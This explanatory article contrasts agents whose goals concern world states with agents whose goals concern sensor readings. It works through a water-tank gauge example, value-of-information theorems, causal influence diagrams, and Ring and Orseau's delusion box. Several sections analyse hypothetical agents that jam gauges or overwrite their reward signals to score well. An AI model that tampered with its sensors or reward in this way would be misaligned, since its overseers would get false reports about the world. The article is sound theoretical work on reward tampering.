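# Accurate Sensors or Favourable Readings: What an Agent's Treatment of Its Sensors Shows About Its Goals

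## What is the difference between caring about the world and caring about readings?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of some outcome, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Few agents can directly observe the facts that bear on their choices. A pilot learns the aircraft's height from an altimeter, and a doctor learns a patient's temperature from a thermometer. Instruments can err or break, and people can interfere with them. An agent's goal may therefore concern the facts themselves, such as a safe altitude, or the display, such as an altimeter needle in the right part of the dial. Agents with these two goals behave in much the same way while the instrument works, but they behave differently when it fails, especially when they have the chance to make it fail.

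The usual model for such situations is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners* (2024) applies it to living organisms. The world is in some *state*, which the agent does not see in full. The agent takes an *action*, which together with the current state determines how likely each next state is. The agent also receives a *reading* (the literature says "observation" or "percept"), which may be noisy and partial. Finally, there is a reward, which in an experiment might be sugar for a rat or money for a human. In that paper the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the reading, which is already a choice about what the agent's goal is.

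The *sensor map* is a table with one row for each state, giving the probability of each reading in that state. It shows which way the sensor errs as well as how often, so a smoke alarm that sounds at burnt toast has a different map from one that stays silent during fires, even if both are wrong equally often.

"State" here means only the features of the world that the sensor is there to report. If it meant everything in the universe, it would include the position of every needle on every dial, and a goal about readings would also be a goal about the state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a camera in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent holds a picture in front of the lens, the camera's relation to the whole scene is unchanged, because it still shows whatever is in front of it, but its relation to the features that matter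 for the task is now quite different.

In decision theory, a *utility* function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. An agent "cares about" something if its utility varies with that thing, whether or not the agent has feelings. The agent need not contain the function. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines utility over whole histories of states and treats it as the designer's measure of performance, which only some agent designs represent internally. Because the designer's measure can differ from the goal the agent pursues, utility below refers to what the agent's own choices maximise.

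### Two goals, one tank

A *world-caring* agent's utility is a function of states and actions, *U*(*s*, *a*), whether or not anyone observes those states. A *percept-caring* agent's utility is a function of readings and actions, *U*(*o*, *a*), whatever produced the readings. When a task runs over many steps, sequences of states or readings replace single ones.

*Agents over Cartesian world models*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), classifies agents this way, by what goes into their utility functions. Its examples of environment-based agents include a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. Its examples of observation-based agents include a game-playing program whose utility depends on the score it observes, and people who would enter the "experience machine", a philosopher's imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences in place of a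 life. The post also allows for mixtures, such as some humans, who value both the state of the world and their own happiness.

A small case makes the difference exact. A keeper looks after a water tank and cannot inspect it directly. The tank leaks with probability 0.2 and holds with probability 0.8. A gauge reads either "normal" or "low", and it is right 9 times in 10 in either state. If the tank holds, the gauge reads "normal" with probability 0.9 and "low" with probability 0.1; if the tank leaks, it reads "low" with probability 0.9 and "normal" with probability 0.1. The keeper knows these numbers. (In general an agent's own assumption about how its readings arise, its *bridge hypothesis*, may differ from the true sensor map.)

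The keeper sees a first reading and then either repairs the tank or waits. A repair costs 3 and guarantees that the tank holds, whatever its condition before. Waiting costs nothing and leaves the tank as it was. The gauge then gives a second reading, based on the tank's current condition, and the episode ends. Both readings have the same error rates, and their errors are independent. In this basic version, the keeper cannot alter the gauge.

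Two keepers face the same situation. The world-caring keeper gets 10 if the tank holds at the end, and the percept-caring keeper gets 10 if the second reading is "normal". For either keeper, repairing lowers each figure in the table by 3.

| Tank after the choice | Second reading | World-caring keeper | Percept-caring keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | "normal" | 10 | 10 |
| holds | "low" | 10 | 0 |
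| leaks | "normal" | 0 | 10 |
| leaks | "low" | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the two middle rows, where the gauge errs. With a perfect gauge, those rows could never occur, and the keepers would get the same utility as each other in every possible outcome. *Agents over Cartesian world models* notes that many toy agents in the literature are in this position. Each state gives a distinct reading, so the agent could be of either type.

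### Why the same record can fit both

The percept-caring keeper still has a reason to care about the tank, because the tank's condition mostly determines the gauge reading and, in the basic version, a repair is the only way the keeper can improve the second reading. Both keepers see the same first reading, draw the same inference about the tank and face the same repair bill. They may well make the same choice every time, however many episodes there are, and in that case nobody could tell from a logbook of readings and repairs which keeper wrote it.

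Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes how caring about the world and caring about readings can stop leading to the same behaviour. Designers want an apricot on a plate, and they reward the agent through a percept that they expect to follow from an apricot being there. They intend a real apricot to be the only effective way to produce that percept, but a sufficiently capable agent would have other ways. On this account, whether the two goals agree depends on how many ways the agent has to get the good reading, and that number can grow with its abilities while its goal stays the same.

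An agent that must learn its goal from rewards faces the same ambiguity about its own goal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider designers who send a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, and who leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

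The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a box that displays a number and a camera pointed at the box. The agent's reward equals the number that the camera sees. While the view is clear, the hypothesis that reward follows the box and the hypothesis that it follows the camera fit every past reward equally well. If the agent then puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, the reward matches the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. No intervention in this set-up could refute the camera hypothesis, because the reward does come through the camera.

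### The observation-utility maximiser

The phrase "utility as a function of observations" can mislead because of its history. In 2011 Daniel Dewey introduced the *observation-utility maximiser*, which Everitt and colleagues describe as an agent that optimises a function of its whole history of actions and observations. *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts such agents with ordinary reward maximisers, which predict what reward they will get and act to increase it, and so have a reason to interfere with whatever system issues the reward. An observation-utility maximiser judges its future plans with its current utility function, so it gains nothing by changing what the scoring system will later report.

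The percept-caring keeper is an observation-utility maximiser of the simplest kind, with the rule "10 if the second reading is 'normal', less 3 for a repair". It has no reason to adopt a new rule that gives 10 for everything, because the change would achieve nothing by its present rule. But it can still have a reason to tamper with the second reading, because the present rule gives 10 for a "normal" reading whether or not the reading is accurate.

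Yet an agent can fit Dewey's description and still care about the world. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shows how to turn a goal about hidden states into a function of history. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then works out how probable each course of hidden events is under that model, and averages the utility of those courses:

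*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* the inferred model, *z* a possible history of hidden states, and the sum runs over all such histories *z*. If a keeper repairs the tank and then sees "low", a function of Hibbard's type gives this history the full 10, minus the cost of the repair, because the history includes the repair and a repaired tank is certain to hold. The percept-caring keeper's rule gives it 0, minus the same cost. Both rules take the same history as input, but Hibbard's agent uses the reading as evidence about the tank, while the percept-caring keeper values the reading itself. So the label "observation-utility" does not prove that an agent cares about readings for their own sake.

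### Wanting to believe that the tank holds

An agent might also want to *believe* that the state is good, which is easy to confuse with wanting a good state or a good reading. The tank example shows that the three can differ. If the keeper repairs the tank and the gauge then reads "low", the reading is bad, but the state is good and the keeper believes it is, knowing that repairs never fail. If the keeper waits while the tank is leaking and the gauge wrongly reads "normal" twice, the reading and the belief are favourable but the state is bad. If a trustworthy colleague reports that the tank is leaking and the needle is stuck at "normal", the reading is good, but the state is bad and the keeper believes it is bad.

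*Agents over Cartesian world models* puts agents whose utility depends on their own internal states in a separate class. One of its examples is a "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy. An agent that wants to believe its tank is sound also belongs in this class.

The two are easy to confuse because an agent that cares about the state of the world can act only on its beliefs about that state. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he cannot hear them, he believes they are resting. He judges them reasonably happy based on his mental model, not on anything he currently observes. But because he wants the dogs to be well, he would act to avoid delusions that kept him from modelling them accurately, while someone who wanted only the comforting belief would have no such motive.

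The world-caring keeper and the keeper who wants to believe the tank is sound both use their present beliefs to forecast the results of each option, but the first forecasts the state of the world and the second forecasts their own later beliefs. If a pill would make them completely confident in the tank, the keeper who wants to believe would rate it highly. The world-caring keeper would consider it worthless because they expect it to make the tank no sounder. The percept-caring keeper would have no use for it either, because it wouldn't affect the gauge.

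### How to draw the two keepers

A *causal influence diagram* is a picture of a decision problem that shows what depends on what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, and round nodes for chance events, meaning everything else that may vary. Utility nodes are octagons in that paper and diamonds in the 2021 paper on reward tampering. A solid arrow means that one item may causally influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the item at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. Every node except the decisions has a probability table. For the decisions, the agent supplies a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does from what it knows.

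Their running example has nearly the same structure as the tank example. A machine-learning system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Solid arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from step count to the recommendation.

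The diagram for the world-caring keeper has four round nodes (the tank before the choice, the first reading, the tank after the choice and the second reading), a square for the choice and a diamond for utility. The tank before the choice has solid arrows to the first reading and to the tank after the choice. A dotted arrow runs from the first reading to the choice. The choice has solid arrows to the tank after the choice and to utility, the latter for the cost of repair. The tank after the choice has solid arrows to utility and to the second reading, which has no outgoing arrows.

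The percept-caring keeper's diagram differs only in the arrow to utility, which starts at the second reading instead of the tank after the choice.

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues use two rules to read such diagrams. The first is that an agent can have a reason to influence an item only if that item lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. The world-caring keeper's second reading lies on no such path, so this keeper has no reason to influence it. In the percept-caring keeper's diagram, the path runs from the choice through the tank and the second reading to utility, so this keeper can have a reason to look after the tank, but only as a means to a favourable second reading.

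Another round node can represent the sensor map at the time of the second reading, with an arrow to that reading. If a keeper could reach the gauge, an arrow would also run from the choice to this node. This would give the percept-caring keeper a second path to utility that bypasses the tank, while for the world-caring keeper the new path would stop at the second reading.

The other rule is that if an item affects utility only through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The first reading is such an item in both diagrams, so neither keeper gains from a first reading that is favourable but uninformative. How much an informative one is worth, its *value of information*, depends on the probabilities and the payoffs. The arrows alone cannot show that it is worth anything, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another.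 A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

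## Why does an agent that cares about the world want accurate sensors?

The world-caring keeper has a reason to keep the gauge accurate, even though an accurate gauge does nothing for the tank directly. The first reading arrives before the keeper chooses between repairing and waiting, and a keeper who knows more about the tank can choose better. In the tank example, we can work out the strength of that reason by hand.

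### What the gauge is worth to the keeper

Suppose first that the keeper has no gauge. If the keeper waits, the tank holds with probability 0.8, so the expected utility of waiting is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Repairing gives 10 − 3 = 7 for certain, so the keeper waits.

With a gauge, the keeper can act differently after "normal" than after "low". The table shows how much each reading contributes to expected utility under each action. For example, the probability that the tank is sound and the gauge reads "normal" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Waiting then yields a utility of 10, which contributes 7.20.

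| First reading | Probability, tank holds | Probability, tank leaks | Waiting contributes | Repairing contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "normal" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 7.20 | 5.18 |
| "low" | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.82 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

Without a gauge, the keeper has to choose one action, and the better column total is 8. With a gauge, the keeper can take the larger figure in each row, which gives 7.20 + 1.82 = 9.02. The difference of 1.02 is the gauge's value of information. All of it comes from the "low" row, where the probability of a leak rises from 0.2 to about 0.69 and repairing becomes the better choice. The "normal" row adds nothing because the keeper waits, as they would have done without a gauge.

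A perfect gauge would let the keeper repair the tank exactly when it leaks, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.40. Looking inside the tank would give the same expected utility.

The cost of a repair and the value of a sound tank are in the same units, so these differences are also prices. If the gauge is about to jam, the keeper will pay up to 1.02 to prevent it, and up to 0.38 more to make the gauge perfect. A gauge jammed at "normal" gives the same reading whether or not the tank leaks, which puts the keeper back at 8. The keeper will therefore never pay to jam it, and someone would have to pay the keeper at least 1.02 to accept the jam. These prices are for the first reading, because the second comes too late to guide the choice.

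### Good's theorem

The calculation illustrates a general result. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of it in 1967 in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The logician Janina Hosiasson had asked the same question in 1931, using the example of a face-down playing card. If we know only that the card came from a full pack, the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. If we then notice a mark on its back, and know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the probability is 1/5. Both figures are correct given the evidence used, but the second seems the better one to act on.

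Good's answer is that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility. Let the agent choose among acts *A*<sub>*j*</sub> without knowing which of the hypotheses *H*<sub>*i*</sub> is true, and let *u*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the utility of act *j* if hypothesis *i* is true. If the agent chooses at once, the best it can expect is

max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*H*<sub>*i*</sub>) *u*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

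Now let the agent first make a free observation with possible outcomes *E*<sub>*k*</sub>. After each outcome it revises its probabilities to *P*(*H*<sub>*i*</sub> | *E*<sub>*k*</sub>) and picks the act that is then best. Before looking, it therefore expects

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*E*<sub>*k*</sub>) max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*H*<sub>*i*</sub> | *E*<sub>*k*</sub>) *u*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

The product of *P*(*E*<sub>*k*</sub>) and *P*(*H*<sub>*i*</sub> | *E*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the probability that both are true, so this equals

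Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*H*<sub>*i*</sub> and *E*<sub>*k*</sub>) *u*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

Exactly one outcome will occur, so the value of choosing at once splits up in the same way:

max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*H*<sub>*i*</sub> and *E*<sub>*k*</sub>) *u*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

The last two expressions differ only in whether the agent picks an act for each outcome or a single act for all of them. Picking an act for each outcome can't give a lower total, because the agent can pick the same act every time. In the tank table, this means adding up the larger figure from each row, instead of taking the larger column total.

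Ahmed and Salow explain the step with an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that chooses the best tax regime for each American state separately does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that imposes the best single regime on the whole country.

The gain is zero when the same act is best whatever the agent observes. Suppose the tank gauge were right only 6 times in 10. A "low" reading would then raise the probability of a leak to about 0.27, but repairing is the better choice only if that probability is above 0.3. The keeper would wait after either reading, so the gauge would be worth nothing, even though it carries some information about the tank. If the gauge's error rate is the same whether or not the tank is leaking, it has value only when it is right more than about 63% of the time. Above that level, each further percentage point of accuracy adds 0.038 to its value. A keeper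 who cares only about the tank can therefore still refuse to pay for a small improvement to a bad gauge.

### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow spell out the assumptions that Good's proof needs. The observation must be free in every respect, including time and lost opportunities. Making it may change the agent's beliefs about the things that determine whether its acts succeed, but it must not change those things themselves. The agent must maximise expected utility, and it must *conditionalise*, which means that on learning a fact it adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on that fact. The possible observations must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that the agent learns exactly which one is true. Finally, the agent must know in advance that it will reason and choose in this way. The tank example meets all these conditions, but Ahmed and Salow argue that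 they can fail in other cases.

The theorem doesn't assume that the signal is reliable. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a gambler can bet a dollar on a horse at even odds, and can first listen to a free tip. The gambler may not trust the tipster, but must have some opinion about how likely the horse is to win after each forecast. The gambler bets if the forecast makes a win more likely than not, and otherwise doesn't. At worst, the tip makes no difference to the choice.

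The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better on any particular occasion. In 100 typical episodes with the tank, the gauge reads "low" 8 times when the tank is sound, and the keeper loses 3 each time on an unnecessary repair. It reads "low" 18 times when the tank is leaking, and the keeper gains 7 each time by repairing it. In the other 74 episodes, the keeper waits and the gauge makes no difference. The net gain is 126 − 24 = 102, or 1.02 per episode. One of Hosiasson's two arguments from 1931 concerns repeated choices like these. In Torsell's reconstruction, if the agent's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of events, a better-informed agent gains at least as much over the whole series as a less informed one, in fact and not only in expectation.

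Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain of what it has observed. A keeper who glimpses the gauge in poor light may be only 80% sure that it reads "low". Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to such cases. His agent follows a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It averages the probabilities it would hold after each possible reading, weighted by how confident it now is in each reading. Free information still never has a negative expected value, and Good's theorem is the special case in which the agent is certain of the reading.

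According to Good, his argument also covered stored evidence, because consulting a record is itself an observation. If the keeper has a logbook of earlier readings and can open it with negligible time and effort, the theorem implies that the keeper should open it.

### Comparing two sensors

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. An agent deciding whether to clean, recalibrate or damage a sensor has to compare two signals. David Blackwell proved a theorem about such comparisons in 1951 and generalised it in 1953.

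It uses the idea of a *garbling*. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other signal alone, without any further access to the state. They might change some readings at random, merge several readings into one, or throw the reading away and write down a fixed word. In symbols, if the original sensor gives reading *r* in state *s* with probability *P*(*r* | *s*), a garbled sensor gives reading *r*′ with probability

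*P*′(*r*′ | *s*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *G*(*r*′ | *r*) · *P*(*r* | *s*),

where *G* is the rule for changing readings. *G* may depend on the original reading but not on the state.

Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. One direction is easy to prove. An agent with the original signal could garble it itself, randomizing if necessary, and then act as it would have with the garbled version, so it can do at least as well with the original. If the second signal is not a garbling of the first, an agent would do better with the second in some decision problem, but this is harder to prove.

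The keeper's gauge is a garbling of a perfect gauge, because flipping one in ten of the perfect gauge's readings at random would reproduce it. A gauge jammed at "normal" is a garbling of both, because replacing every reading with "normal" would reproduce it. A jammed gauge therefore can't serve an agent that cares about the world better than a working one, whatever the agent wants from the tank and however likely a leak is, provided that jamming the gauge changes nothing else the agent cares about. So the keeper's refusal to pay for a jam doesn't depend on the figures of 10, 3 and 0.2.

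A gauge that is wrong 9 times in 10 would be as useful to the keeper as the present one. Swapping its two labels turns it into the present gauge, so each is a garbling of the other. A keeper who knew about the swap would treat "normal" as the warning and still expect 9.02. An agent that cares about the world wants a sensor to give it information about the state, and a false reading can do that if the agent knows how the sensor errs.

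Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked the same way for every agent. One gauge might never miss a leak but read "low" for one sound tank in five, while another never gives a false alarm but misses one leak in five. If a repair costs 3, the keeper's expected payoff is 8.92 with the first gauge and 9.12 with the second. If a repair costs only 1, false alarms matter less, and the payoffs are 9.64 and 9.44. Each gauge is better at one of these repair costs, so by Blackwell's theorem neither is a garbling of the other. "More accurate" therefore doesn't fully describe what an agent that cares about the world wants, because its payoffs determine which errors it most wants to avoid.

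### Reading the incentive off a diagram

Causal influence diagrams let us find these incentives before anyone has put numbers on them. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of Alignment Forum posts by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, and his sprinkler also affects the grass.

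An item has value of information for Mr Jones if knowing it before he decides could increase the expected greenness of the grass. The weather has this value. So does the forecast, because it is evidence about the weather, but the newspaper's arrival does not.

In the diagram, this depends on whether information can travel from the item to something the agent wants and can influence. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them. Someone can reason back from the forecast to the weather and then forward to the grass, even though the forecast doesn't cause the grass to grow. Observing an intermediate item can close such a route. If Mr Jones could see the sky, he would learn nothing more from a forecast based only on that sky. The full criterion, which Everitt and colleagues prove in their 2019 paper on agent incentives, also covers routes that an observation opens. For example,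 if two independent causes can each set off an alarm, then once it has sounded, learning whether one cause occurred changes how likely the other is.

*Value of control* concerns what the agent would like to influence, if it could. The 2019 paper defines an item as having value of control if the agent could raise its maximum expected utility by replacing the item's probability table with another and then choosing the best policy for the new situation. For the forecast, the table gives the probability of each forecast in each kind of weather, so it is the forecast's sensor map. Mr Jones could choose a table that makes the forecast always right, or one that makes it always sunny.

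The first step in the graphical test is to remove every information link that carries nothing useful to the decision, such as the link from the newspaper. An item can have value of control only if a path of arrows still leads from it to utility. The weather and the forecast pass this test, but the newspaper does not. The path from the weather to the grass bypasses Mr Jones's decision, so he would like to change the weather itself. The forecast can affect the grass only through his decision to water, so he would like to control it only to make it more accurate.

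The same is true of any item that affects utility only through the agent's decisions, because an agent doesn't need a sensor to influence its own choices. Suppose the tank keeper repairs after "low" and waits after "normal". Forcing the gauge to read "normal" would make the keeper wait every time, but the keeper could do that without touching the gauge and would expect 8 either way. The agent could directly adopt any pattern of choices that a manipulated reading could produce, unless the pattern depends on the state. For that, it needs a reading that carries information about the state.

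The 2019 paper applies the same distinction to its fitness tracker example. A machine-learning system uses the tracker's step count to recommend a calorie intake. The system has an incentive for direct control over the user's physical activity, because exercise improves fitness whatever the system recommends. Its only incentive to influence the step count is to get better information, for example through a firmware update that makes the count more accurate. The tracker also estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The system has no incentive to improve this estimate, because it already has the step count and the estimate adds no information.

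An agent can have reason to observe something but not to control it, or the reverse. For example, exercise also leaves the user with dirty gym clothes, which might reveal activity that the tracker missed. The system would therefore gain by observing the clothes, but not by dirtying them, since that makes nobody fitter. If the system already knows exactly how the tracker's firmware works, it would gain nothing by learning about the designer, but a more skilful designer would have made a better tracker.

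Both tests concern what an agent would like, even if the agent cannot bring it about. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, but no arrow in the diagram leads from his sprinkler to the weather. Similarly, the keeper's wish for an accurate first reading affects their behaviour only if they can service the gauge beforehand. Adding servicing to the diagram as a separate decision creates a path from servicing to the sensor map, then to the first reading, the later choice, the tank and finally utility. Because this path runs through the later choice, the keeper who cares about the world services the gauge only to inform that choice.

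### An agent with a switch that overwrites its readings

The keeper knows from the start how the gauge works, but Hibbard considers an agent that has to learn how its readings arise and can overwrite them at any time. Its goal is what Hibbard calls a *model-based* utility function, which is defined over hidden states that the agent infers from its history.

Its world contains three hidden variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is true or false. They change at every time step:

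- *s* becomes true if *r* and *v* differed on the previous step and false if they matched, with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.
- *r* takes the value that *s* had on the previous step.
- *v* takes the value that *r* had on the previous step.

The agent receives two readings, *o* and *p*. Normally *o* shows *s* and *p* shows *v*, while nothing shows *r*. The agent also has a switch, *b*. When *b* is on, *o* and *p* show whatever values the agent has chosen. This is a simple *delusion box*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's name for an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its readings before it receives them. On every step the agent also sets a variable *a*, its guess about *r*. It gets 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

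The agent first learns how the world works during a training period. With the switch off, the two readings normally run through a repeating sequence of seven pairs. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven places in a sequence, so there must be at least one more variable behind the readings. The switch provides further evidence of this. If the agent turns it on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes at the place it would have reached without the interruption, so something in the world must have kept advancing while the readings showed other values. Hibbard argues, without offering this part as a complete proof, that after enough training the agent is very likely to arrive at the correct model. During training, the agent overwrites its readings only to find out what the switch does.

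The designers can't refer to *r* by name, because the agent hasn't yet learned a model when they write its utility function. They describe it as the variable in the environment that neither reading shows, and the agent looks for a match in the model it later learns. Hibbard acknowledges that this can fail, since the model might contain no matching variable or several.

After training, the agent chooses its guesses to maximise utility. The expected utility of guessing "true" or "false" is the probability that the guess about *r* is correct, given the agent's history and its model. The highest expected utility it can get is therefore the probability of the likelier answer, which is 0.5 when it has no idea and approaches 1 as it becomes more certain. The readings matter to the agent only as evidence about *r*.

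With the switch off, the agent can guess well, because it saw *s* on the previous step and *r* now has that value. With the switch on, *o* shows only what the agent put there, so it isn't evidence of anything. The agent then has to extrapolate from older readings, and each unseen step adds another chance that *s* took the unexpected value. Under the transition rules, the agent's next guess is right with probability 0.99 after one overwritten step, about 0.94 after 10 in a row, and about 0.66 after 100. In the long run, the probability falls to 0.5. Since overwriting lowers the agent's expected utility and has no benefit, the agent leaves the switch off.

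In Hibbard's second example, an agent has to predict a variable that it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps, and then a fair coin toss sets the next value. The agent gets 1 whenever its guess on one step matches the variable on the next. An agent that watches the variable can predict three steps in every four with certainty and has an even chance on the fourth, so Hibbard puts its expected utility at 0.875 per step. If it permanently leaves on the switch that overwrites its readings, its expected utility falls to 0.5. But it needs only one accurate reading after each toss, so it could overwrite the three readings in between without lowering its expected utility. It therefore has a reason to protect only the readings it can still learn from, and Hibbard notes that it would have no such reason at all in a fully deterministic world that it had already learned to predict.

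Both examples work only if the agent takes into account its own actions as well as its readings. When the switch is on, the agent can make *o* and *p* show exactly the sequence they would show with the switch off. It could not tell from the readings alone whether it had a clear view of the world. It can recognise the sequence as worthless only because its history also includes turning the switch on.

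## Why does an agent that cares about readings falsify them?

The percept-caring keeper gets 10 if the second reading is "normal", and until now a repair was the only way to make that reading more likely. Suppose that after seeing the first reading, the keeper can also jam the gauge at "normal" instead of repairing the tank or waiting. Jamming subtracts *c* from what the keeper gets and leaves the tank as it was, but it guarantees that the second reading is "normal". Jamming is therefore worth 10 − *c*, whether or not the tank leaks.

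The value of the other options depends on the first reading. After "low", the probability of a leak is about 0.69. If the keeper waits, the second reading is "normal" with probability 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.35. A repair raises that probability to 0.9 but costs 3. After "normal", the probability of a leak is only about 0.03, and a keeper who waits will see "normal" again with probability about 0.88.

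| First reading | Waiting | Repairing | Jamming | The keeper jams if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "normal" | 8.78 | 6 | 10 − *c* | *c* is below about 1.22 |
| "low" | 3.46 | 6 | 10 − *c* | *c* is below 4 |

The keeper will pay more to jam the gauge after a "low" reading because the alternatives are worse. It will pay up to 4, because jamming saves the 3 that a repair would cost and removes the one-in-ten chance, worth another 1, that the gauge reads "low" on a repaired tank. With a perfect gauge, the keeper would still pay up to 3 to jam it after "low", but nothing after "normal". In that case the tank would certainly be sound and the second reading would certainly be "normal" too.

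When jamming is impossible, this keeper repairs the tank after every "low" reading. The tank is then holding at the end of 98% of episodes, and the second reading is "normal" in about 88%. When jamming is possible and carries any penalty below 4, the keeper never repairs the tank, which holds in only 80% of episodes. If there is no penalty, the second reading is always "normal".

The option to jam the gauge also changes how much the first reading is worth to the keeper. If the keeper cannot jam the gauge, the first reading is worth 0.66, because it shows when to repair. If jamming costs less than 1.22, the keeper jams the gauge after either reading, so the first reading is worth nothing. At higher costs, the first reading becomes useful again. If jamming costs 3, the same as a repair, the reading is worth 0.92, because it shows when to jam. The world-caring keeper has no use for the second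 reading, so it would not jam the gauge at any positive cost.

### The delusion box

The keeper can jam the gauge only at "normal". In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents with complete control over what they receive. They divide the world outside the agent into an *inner environment* and a delusion box. At each time step *t*, the inner environment produces a true observation *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the agent receives

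*o*<sub>*t*</sub> = *d*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is a function from observations to observations. The agent chooses this function. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box to run and an act that affects the inner environment. At the start the box runs the identity function, which passes on every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing in it reacts to the agent's choice of delusion.

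A function that returns "normal" for every input acts like a jammed gauge. Other functions might change only one part of an observation. Whichever function the agent chooses, the output can't contain any information that the true observation lacks, so an agent that wants readings only as evidence gains nothing from the box. This is why the agent Hibbard designed in reply leaves its switch off.

### Four agents and what they do with the box

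Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. Each is modelled on AIXI, an idealised learning agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. It gives each program a prior probability, discards those that its history contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility.

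The *reward-seeking* agent (a reinforcement-learning agent in the paper) receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of every observation, and its utility is that number, so it programs the box to replace the number with 1. It can leave the rest of the observation untouched and stay as well informed about the world as before. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike the human, can still reason and receive information.

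The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its sequence of observations passes some test, and each step of delay halves the value of passing. It uses the box to feed itself the shortest sequence that passes. Suppose this sequence takes 3 steps and reaching the goal in the inner environment takes 10. If *p* is the probability that a box exists, trying to use it is worth at least *p* × 2<sup>−3</sup>, while reaching the goal without it is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>. The agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 2<sup>−7</sup>, or 1 in 128. If the box saves only one step, *p* must exceed one half.

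The *prediction-seeking* agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It will often mispredict a complicated world, so it does better with a box that always gives it the same observation. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will discover the box before it has learned to predict the world. Each wrong prediction rules out hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent needs fewer mistakes to settle on a hypothesis with a higher prior probability. The hypothesis that the world contains a box has a higher prior than any exact description of a world with a box. If the priors were 1/8 and 1/1024, the agent would need about 3 mistakes to become convinced of the box and about 10 to learn the whole environment. Once convinced, it programs the box to give it a predictable sequence. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to overwrite the observations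 themselves, so it can no longer see the world.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior probability of all the programs that fit its history *h*. When it uses the box, it receives the output of its own program, which would be the same in every environment that contains a box. Only observations from the inner environment can help it tell those environments apart, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box "consistently". It may still try the box, because a working box rules out every environment without one. They make the argument for a version that already knows its true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

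All four utility functions take the agent's history of readings and actions as their input, and none refers directly to the state of the inner environment. An agent with such a goal has a reason to falsify its readings only if it can write ones that score well by its own standard. The first three agents can do this easily, but the knowledge-seeking agent values readings it could not have predicted, and it can predict whatever it writes itself.

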